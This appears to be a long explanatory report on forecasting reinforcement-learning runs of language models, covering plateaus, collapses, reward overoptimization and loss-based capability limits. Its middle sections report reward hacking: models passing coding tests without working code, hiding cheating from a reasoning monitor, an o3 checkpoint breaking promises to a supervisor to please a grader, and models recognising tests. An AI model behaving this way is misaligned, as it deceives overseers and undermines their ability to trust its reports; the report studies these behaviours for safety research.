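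Partial credit has been a less reliable predictor. It rose and levelled off on both HAS and PREPEND, but the rate of complete solutions later rose suddenly only on HAS. Partial credit is better evidence that a model has something to learn from than that it will eventually find complete solutions.

Zhu and colleagues looked in failed attempts for signs that the model would soon solve a problem. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token and took the ratio of the average over the first 20% of an answer to the average over the whole answer. In failed answers, this ratio tended to be higher on problems that the model solved within the next few steps than on problems that stayed unsolved. The ratio could help a team rank unsolved problems, but the researchers show a difference between groups and do not report how often it correctly identifies a problem that will soon be solved.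 They also claim that it predicts how many problems a whole batch will unlock. The evidence is weak, since the two training continuations they compared unlocked nearly the same number of training problems, 120 and 118 on average.

### Is the jump only in the score?

A well-known objection holds that sudden rises come from the choice of score. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about language models of increasing size, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that discontinuous measures create apparent jumps where continuous ones show steady change. For example, if a task takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^30. Raising q from 80% to 90% lifts the completion rate from 0.1% to 4%, while a similar increase in q, from 90% to 99%, lifts it from 4% to 74%.

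A strict pass mark explains some jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored pretraining checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave the correct answer, which changes continuously. Performance still began to rise only after loss fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to do addition from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure of error, the models fell into two clusters instead of spreading out evenly.

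The objection is partly right about DELTA-Code. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a program that fails one test out of ten scores the same as one that fails them all, and partial credit revealed progress that this score missed. But partial credit also levelled off long before the model could solve the puzzles, so switching to it would not have predicted when the rise would come. The jump also matters in practice, because a factory that sorts most robots correctly still doesn't solve the puzzle.

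If the success rate p follows the replicator equation, its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in a straight line throughout training, so a forecaster who plots the log-odds instead of p sees no jump. But the log-odds are hard to measure early in training. At a success rate of 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 attempts to see ten successes, and if the true rate is zero, the log-odds can't be plotted.

Changing the scale cannot solve the problem in hide-and-seek, because Baker and colleagues would have had to think of box surfing before the players discovered it. They could then have tracked how often seekers tried to ride a box, and might have seen the number rise slowly before the strategy succeeded.

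## Runs that stall, collapse or game their score

A run can also fall below its trend. A steadily rising score may stall for hundreds of steps or drop most of the way back to where it began. A run can fail even when its score follows the forecast, if the model learns something its developers did not want.

### When the learning signal runs out

Under GRPO, a group of answers that all succeed teaches the model nothing, just like one in which they all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

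1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of 16 that give a signal | Groups of 512 that give a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% or 90% | 81% | 100% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.6% | 40% |

Successful training moves problems down this table. Suppose a run starts with every problem at 50%, and half of them reach 99%. The run still generates every answer, but only about 57% of its groups of 16 now provide a training signal. The score then flattens because the problems have become too easy, so the plateau isn't evidence that the model has reached its limit. A team can detect this early by logging the share of groups with mixed results. Some recipes, including DAPO, discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and draw new problems to replace them, which works until useful problems run low.

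The shortage gets worse when a model's answers to a problem become nearly identical, because they then tend to succeed or fail together, which moves the success rate towards 0% or 100%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcing correct answers narrows the range of outputs, while penalising wrong ones preserves it. A team whose model is losing variety can therefore give the penalties more weight.

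### Plateaus that were not ceilings

A penalty that keeps training stable can also make a run stall. Many RL recipes penalise the model for drifting away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL. They measure the drift by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the current model gives its own answers and the probability the reference copy gives them. The penalty grows as the model drifts. Eventually an update that would raise the reward would raise the penalty by as much, and the score levels off.

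ProRL, which Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2025, got around this with resets. Whenever the validation score stalled or fell, the team replaced the reference copy with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's record of past updates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way for more than 2,000 steps, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its average pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in coding and 55 on logic puzzles. A forecaster who fitted a sigmoid just before a reset could easily have mistaken the stall for a ceiling.

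The team also argues that long training gave the model new abilities, because it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of solvable problems grew least where the original model was already strong. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked internal features of models during RL and found small, gradual changes, mostly in features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features recovered around 80% of RL's gain. Both findings could be right, since most of an average gain can come from abilities the model already had, while a few unfamiliar tasks, such as the logic puzzles, require new ones.

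Progress under the ProRL recipe levelled off again after about 3,000 steps. In a follow-up called BroRL, Jian Hu and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem into the hundreds, and the model resumed improving. Their explanation is that each update also shifts the probabilities of answers the model didn't sample, sometimes in the wrong direction, and that this side effect shrinks as the sample grows. More frequent rare successes can't fully explain the improvement, because one group of 512 answers takes as much computation as 32 groups of 16 and, on equally hard problems, produces the same number of successes on average.

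So a fitted ceiling depends on the training conditions, including the reference copy, the number of attempts and the supply of problems. A team can test a plateau by running several short branches from the same checkpoint, leaving one unchanged and resetting the reference copy or allowing more attempts in the others. If every branch stays flat, the ceiling is more believable, though an untried change might still raise it.

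### How a healthy run collapses

Khatri and colleagues raised their runs' ceiling by reducing the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. This mismatch can also make a run collapse. The two programs hold the same weights but round numbers and order their calculations differently. The update rule is designed for answers that come from the model being trained, but in effect they come from a slightly different one.

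Small differences add up over a long answer. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities typically differ by 0.01 per token, or about 1% in probability. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to about 0.32 over 1,000 tokens, which puts the probability of the whole answer off by a factor of 1.4. Over 10,000 tokens they add up to about 1.0, a factor of 2.7. Reasoning models often write longer answers as RL proceeds, so a mismatch that was harmless early in a run can cause problems later.

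Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published an example in September 2025. In a run on mathematics problems, the reward rose normally for about 300 steps, then collapsed as the two programs' probabilities diverged sharply. Two other versions kept improving. One corrected each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, and the other used software rewritten so that both programs computed exactly the same numbers. A forecaster who saw only the first 300 rewards would have had little reason to expect such different outcomes.

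Later that year, Penghui Qi and colleagues at Sea AI Lab traced much of the mismatch to BF16, the number format most teams use. FP16, an older format of the same size, has three more bits of precision, which makes rounding errors eight times smaller, but it covers a narrower range of magnitudes. The researchers trained on problems that the starting model solved sometimes but not always, so a sound method should eventually have solved nearly all of them. Standard methods collapsed in BF16 before reaching that level, while the FP16 runs were stable. Training on such problems is a useful test before an expensive run, because the team knows roughly where the training score should end.

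Cutting answers off at the length limit causes a different kind of collapse, and was the usual source of trouble in Khatri and colleagues' runs. A cut-off answer gets no reward even if every step so far was right, so training makes the model less likely to use long reasoning that would have succeeded.

The usual remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the trouble and change whatever caused it. Later scores then come from a different recipe, so the forecaster should issue a new forecast. The original forecast should also allow for collapse. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance below its low end, so if the forecaster thinks the run has a 15% chance of collapsing and not recovering, the low end has to be a collapsed score.

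### The last checkpoint is seldom the best

Even a run that never collapses may end below its best performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained three small models on each of three sets of mathematics problems, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps for 1,000 steps. They compared five rules for choosing which of the ten checkpoints to keep, testing each combination of model and training set on four benchmarks, which gave 36 comparisons. Taking the last checkpoint was the best rule, or tied for best, in only 7 of the 36.

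Choosing the last checkpoint was the best of the five rules in 7 of 36 comparisons, about what we would expect by chance, so the last checkpoint was neither unusually good nor unusually bad. Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score did no better, averaging 18.5% across all 36 comparisons against 18.7% for the last checkpoint. The validation problems resembled the training problems but the benchmarks did not, so the checkpoint that scored best on validation was not reliably the best on the benchmarks.

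The team's own method averaged 19.9%. It takes the questions from recent training steps on which the model was least confident and picks the checkpoint that earned the highest reward on them. This takes almost no extra computation because the training program already records these numbers. But the gain over the last checkpoint is only 1.2 points, and the researchers tuned the method on one of the four benchmarks they used to judge it. Large models may also behave differently.

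A forecaster needs to know how the team will choose the final model, because picking the checkpoint with the highest measured score tends to overstate its ability. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score has a random error of 1.1 points. The highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, so a correct forecast of the model's true ability could appear too low. If the noise comes from sampling the model's answers, scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh answers removes most of this error. If the noise comes from the choice of problems, the team needs fresh problems too.

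### When more reward means worse answers

A model can raise its score without getting better at the task. The classic measurements of this are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They studied RL with a learned reward, in which one neural network, called a reward model, grades the answers of another. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and treated its grades as the true quality of each answer. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, and trained language models to get high grades from the smaller ones.

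The imitation's score kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. For RL, true quality R followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are numbers fitted to the experiment. The slope is α − β − β × ln d, which reaches zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

True quality peaks there. According to the formula, the whole gain is gone when d reaches e (about 2.7) times that value. The next table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4.

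| d | KL divergence | True quality, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The peak can in principle be forecast from early checkpoints, because R/d is a straight line when plotted against ln d. With exact measurements at d = 1 and d = 2, the forecast peak is at a KL divergence of 20. But if the second measurement is 1.50 instead of 1.45, an error of less than 4%, the forecast moves to 35, where true quality would already be falling. The method also needs a reliable measure of quality at the early checkpoints, and teams usually use a learned reward because such measurements are expensive.

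Gao and colleagues found that true performance improved more before declining when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. Verifiable rewards avoid part of this problem by replacing the learned grader with an automatic check, but the check can also have gaps.

### Reward hacking in reasoning models

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. In 2025, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned during RL to pass coding tests without writing working code. Many of its training tasks had the weaknesses it exploited, so the cheating became widespread. A second model caught most of the cheating by reading the first model's reasoning. When the team penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

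Qi and colleagues at Anthropic later produced such behaviour on purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that in August 2026 they trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks in dozens of recorded examples. It did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

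A successful hack shows up on a training curve as a success. If a check passes 70% of answers and one in eight of those is a hack, the true success rate is about 61%. Like any rewarded strategy, a hack spreads slowly while it is rare and then quickly, so its curve can look just like that of a newly discovered skill. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which tested language models in four controlled environments with loopholes, warns that standard performance monitoring can miss this kind of learning.

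Someone has to read the answers, especially after an unexpected jump in the score. If a person reads 100 randomly chosen rewarded answers and finds no hacks, the true share of hacks is probably below 3%. Running the rewarded programs on a second set of tests, kept out of training, checks far more answers but misses any hack that passes both sets.

### Later checkpoints sided more with the grader

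A model that never cheats may be behaving well only because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which a model can do out of habit without considering the grader.

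The trouble for measurement is that a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike whenever the grader and the developer want the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made them want different things. They took two copies of the same checkpoint and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the user or developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. They chose this method over simply stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. The measure, as their companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* defines it, is

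grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from one capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The pull towards the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed small or changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

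The clearest result comes from a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task when OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty when leadership wants the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
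|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling noise can't explain the growth from 16 to 78. When both checkpoints believed that honesty would be rewarded, the late one was also the more honest. An evaluator who tested them only in that condition would have concluded that RL had made the model more trustworthy.

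Several checks support the method. A model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a grader gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. When the team trained models to please one authority, the gap on short programming tasks was largest for that authority. However, the beliefs were artificial, and the run had not been through the safety training that released models receive. Some models also recognised versions of the test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

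Someone reading only the models' reasoning would have missed some of the reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to bring it out, two checkpoints from the o3 line mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it.

### Why traits spread that nobody rewarded

No one had set out to make o3 care about graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how a trait can spread without being a target of the reward. They borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give every answer a trait score s, which might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average score. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait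 is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The first term measures selection, meaning that the trait spreads if answers that have it gain more probability than other answers do, whatever the reason. The second term measures changes in an answer's own trait score. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the answer alone, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever checkpoint produced it.

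Suppose 20% of answers have the trait, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.08 and the probability of the others by 0.98. The covariance between the trait and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.08 − 0.2 = 0.016, so the share of answers with the trait rises to 21.6%, whether or not the reward was meant to favour it.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggestion. The model was rewarded only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right half the time or more, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing with the user had been a good way to get the right answer in training. The equation closely matched the rise in how often the model followed wrong suggestions.

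The equation accounts for a change only after it has happened, because ω compares two checkpoints and the later one must already exist. Forecasting with it requires assuming that the covariance will persist. Checking whether answers with the trait currently earn above-average rewards gives the likely direction of the next step, but it is a much weaker guide to the next thousand steps.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of an unwanted trait. The team reports that it worked in experiments on different RL pipelines and models.

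One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* hypothesises from a toy model that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit that exploits one kind of task is useless on the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly all of them. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail however unlikely it was at the start of training, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when variety and initial likelihood are plotted on logarithmic axes. A qualitative account from Redwood Research adds that RL favours patterns of thought that bring about their own selection, but that how likely each pattern was beforehand also affects which one prevails. Varied problems were part of the recipe that kept ProRL improving, but if these arguments are right, the same variety may also teach a model to think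 about its grader. Nobody has reported a grader gap for ProRL's checkpoints, so it is unknown whether this happened in that run.

### Forecasting ability without forecasting behaviour

A forecast of a model's capabilities therefore doesn't tell a developer how the model will behave, even if the model is a very simple agent. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. It would have earned the same score if it had learned to look for the coin, so extrapolating the score could not have shown which behaviour it had learned.

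Developers can also use RL to train behaviour directly, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did with traits such as truthfulness and fairness, to study whether the good behaviour would extend beyond the situations in training. A model's final behaviour depends partly on what the training rewards, which the amount of compute on the horizontal axis doesn't show. There is also no reliable way to infer that behaviour from the training history. The field still lacks a principled account of how past training shapes an agent's goals, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

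For now, developers have to measure behaviour at successive checkpoints, as they do with ability. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting until a model is in use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a November 2026 agreement that will give Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, selected OpenAI checkpoints and training data. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether training avoided giving models an incentive to subvert oversight. Such an audit can detect a growing grader gap, but predicting the gap's size at the end of a run is harder. No one has yet tested behavioural forecasts on hundreds of runs, as Zhao and colleagues did for losses and rewards.

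## From a forecast score to a forecast of what the model can do

Developers usually care about a score because of what it suggests the model can do. They want to know whether the finished model could carry out a research project or break into a company's network, and few checkpoint scores measure that directly. The forecaster therefore needs a second prediction, from the score to the ability, and its error comes on top of the error in the first. If f is the curve that converts a score s into an ability, then for small errors

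error in ability ≈ f′(s) × (error in score) + (error in f)

The slope f′(s) is how many points the ability changes for each point of score. If the two error terms are independent, their variances add. For example, if the score forecast contributes a typical error of 15 points and the conversion contributes 20, the total is √(15² + 20²), or 25 points.

### Two points of error over many steps

Even a very good score forecast can add 15 points of error to a forecast of how often the model completes a task. Suppose a benchmark measures how often an agent gets a single step right, and the task people care about needs n correct steps in a row. If the steps are independent and the agent can't undo a mistake, it completes the task with probability pⁿ, where p is its single-step score. The table shows this probability for three forecasts of p, with brackets giving the range if the forecast is off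 by up to 2 points in either direction.

| Steps needed | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 95% | Forecast of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% (53–66%) | 77% (70–86%) | 90% (82–100%) |
| 20 | 12% (8–19%) | 36% (23–54%) | 67% (44–100%) |
| 50 | 0.5% (0.2–1.5%) | 8% (3–22%) | 36% (13–100%) |
| 100 | 0.003% (0.0003–0.02%) | 0.6% (0.07–5%) | 13% (2–100%) |

The slope of this curve is n × pⁿ⁻¹, which is about 7.5 for 20 steps at 95%, so a two-point difference in score becomes a difference of about 15 points in task success. Near the top of the scale, the score is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. An agent that gets 96% of steps right can complete a 17-step task about half the time. The task length it can complete at that rate rises to 34 steps at 98% and 69 at 99%, and has no limit at 100%.

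The conversion can also be wrong even when the score is exactly right. Suppose the agent gets every step right on half of the tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 95%. Its success rate over 20 steps is then 56%, compared with 36% if every task is equally hard. If the average could be anywhere from 93% to 97%, with all of the errors still in the harder half, the success rate ranges from 52% to 65%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the tasks are equally hard has to allow for both cases, which widens the range to 23–65%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would succeed more often than these figures suggest.

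### Testing long tasks directly

One way to avoid multiplying steps is to test whole tasks. METR, an evaluation organisation, records how long skilled people take to complete each task and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. But these estimates are also imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show its limit.

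The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A forecaster can therefore predict the growth rate more confidently than the length of task a particular model will manage, although the task length is what matters for deciding whether that model is dangerous.

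A completed benchmark task may also fall short of useful work. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader argument from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Some of that gap may come from staff handing over harder tasks as the models improve, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job one can safely delegate.

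### OpenAI's record of loss and ability

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki tries to connect abilities to a single number, the pretrained model's log-perplexity. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing, which led the company to develop reasoning models. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to settle open mathematical problems.

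Pachocki matched these levels to abilities in hindsight, and OpenAI acknowledges in its post that the match was not at all clear beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Forecasters also can't extrapolate from these past matches, because fluent conversation and mathematical discovery are not two values on one scale. Pachocki forecasts new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't identify which ones a developer should test for.

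Particular abilities are hard to infer from loss, partly because loss is an average over every token. If a model suddenly learns something that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, the average falls by only 0.0002. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden advances happen often during training but disappear in this average. Their method, POLCA, breaks up the changes in loss to find these advances.

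### The same loss with different abilities

Anthropic responded in December with its own figures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't depend on RL at all. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the numbers behind this argument in a table that lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch capability index.

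| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same effect on a smaller scale. All three had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test text, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

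Loss predicted index scores much better among models that Anthropic trained within a few months of each other. Between June and November 2026, its models went from a loss of 0.250 and an index score of 169.9 (Fable 5) to a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3 (an unreleased internal model). A straight line between those two points misses the five models in between by at most 3.4 index points. The line was fitted in hindsight, and both measures were improving over time anyway, so it can't show that lower loss caused the gains. Still, it suggests that a developer can learn a useful conversion from loss to index score from its own recent models, and should expect that conversion to fail when post-training (everything done to a model after pretraining) changes substantially.

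The blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Someone watching only OpenAI's loss would have missed the acceleration that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

### When will loss reach the next level?

Loss has since started to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the figures OpenAI had published for its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times, and the capability index did not accelerate by nearly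 as much.

The choice of slope matters a great deal for planning. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the new rate, a successor would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with about one and a half years at the old rate. It would reach 0.68 in about four months at the new rate, compared with nearly two and a half years at the old one.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) criticises METR for leaving out an ordinary explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, part of the steep fall came from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. A footnote in OpenAI's post partly supports this, since it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term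 research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to AI automating the work. However, Pachocki expects that AI could bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, in which case the steep slope could continue for a different reason.

The measurements may account for some of the bend. Toby Ord, whose analysis of RL scaling relied on similar plots, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the plot corrects for that.

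A same-run forecast avoids most of these problems, since a run normally keeps one tokenizer, one test text and one method throughout. The Tea Leaves tests showed that a developer can predict a run's final loss fairly well from the first fifth of the run, but the developer may still not know what the model will be able to do at that loss.

### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki nevertheless wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross the first limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit in the same way. On 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed such a tiered system. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that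 they promised to publish perplexity results regularly but did not specify a role for governments or any consequences for companies that broke the rules.

The post lists four weaknesses of the metric. As discussed above, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses advances outside pretraining. A third weakness is that nobody knows how low loss can go, because every text is partly unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits might allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

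The fourth weakness is that companies use different test texts, training data and tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. Researchers can correct for this by converting to bits per byte,

bits per byte = loss/(ln 2 × average bytes per token)

so that a loss of 0.80 with 4 bytes per token and a loss of 1.00 with 5 bytes per token both come to 0.29. The test text still has to be the same. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has access to OpenAI's test set.

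Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond to such a limit. A company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model after RL, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. This would have almost no downside for the company because customers don't pay for low loss, whereas making a finished product look weaker usually means losing sales or lying. A company could also keep pretraining under the limit and add much heavier RL, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a flaw in a reward can teach the model to pursue the score itself.

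He offers as early evidence the automated misalignment scores of four recent Claude models, which improved from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved differently in the audit than it would elsewhere. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability scores after post-training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

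The two companies agree more on forecasting than on policy. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, and Pachocki's proposal already allows other measurements. Because o3's ability did not show in its loss, a limit based on loss alone would be easy to get around, even if nobody manipulated the loss figure.

### Predicting what post-training can reach

If post-training accounts for so much, a forecaster might try to predict how far it can raise a score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the scores developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used public results for about 5,000 models and evaluated around 2,400 more. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores after post-training, so that only 2% of models should score above the curve.

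At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, the attainable score on the curves is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are close to the best results anyone achieved with that much compute. A typical team's model would score lower, but the upper end is the right thing to forecast for someone worried about dangerous abilities.

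Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to one period's models and tested them on the next period's. The average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. This is an error in the share of models that fall below the curve, which should be 98%, not in the predicted score. An error of 2.2 points could mean that 4.2% of newer models scored above the curve, about twice the intended 2%. On a separate measure of how closely the curves track the 98th percentile, the sigmoid's error was 21% lower than the flat line's.

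The tests also stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered, and most of the periods lasted about three months. They show that the boundary is fairly stable from one period to the next, but predicting a much larger model would be a harder test. On four of the six benchmarks, the calibration error stayed within 2 points. On mathematics, newer models beat the boundary more often than expected because methods kept improving. The team estimates that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge.

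### Allowing for elicitation

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. A checkpoint from the middle of a run has usually had little elicitation. It may lack the search tools, the high limit on answer length or the final training that the released system will have, so a forecast based on its score will understate what that system can do, even if the forecaster extends the curve perfectly.

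How much a forecast score understates what the model can do depends on the task and on how much elicitation is still to come. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result on AIME 2024 by about 9 points without changing the model. A little further training can also make a large difference. METR trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples in which they followed instructions about how to write their reasoning. On tasks different from those in the examples, the average rate at which the models followed such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. An evaluator who tested only the original models would have underestimated this ability threefold, which matters for safety because developers monitor models' reasoning.

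GPT-4o and o3 are 22 index points apart, which suggests how large the gap can become with large-scale RL, although some of the difference came from methods that did not exist when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the attainable boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A forecaster can therefore add a small allowance when predicting scores on a knowledge test but needs a much larger one for a reasoning test.

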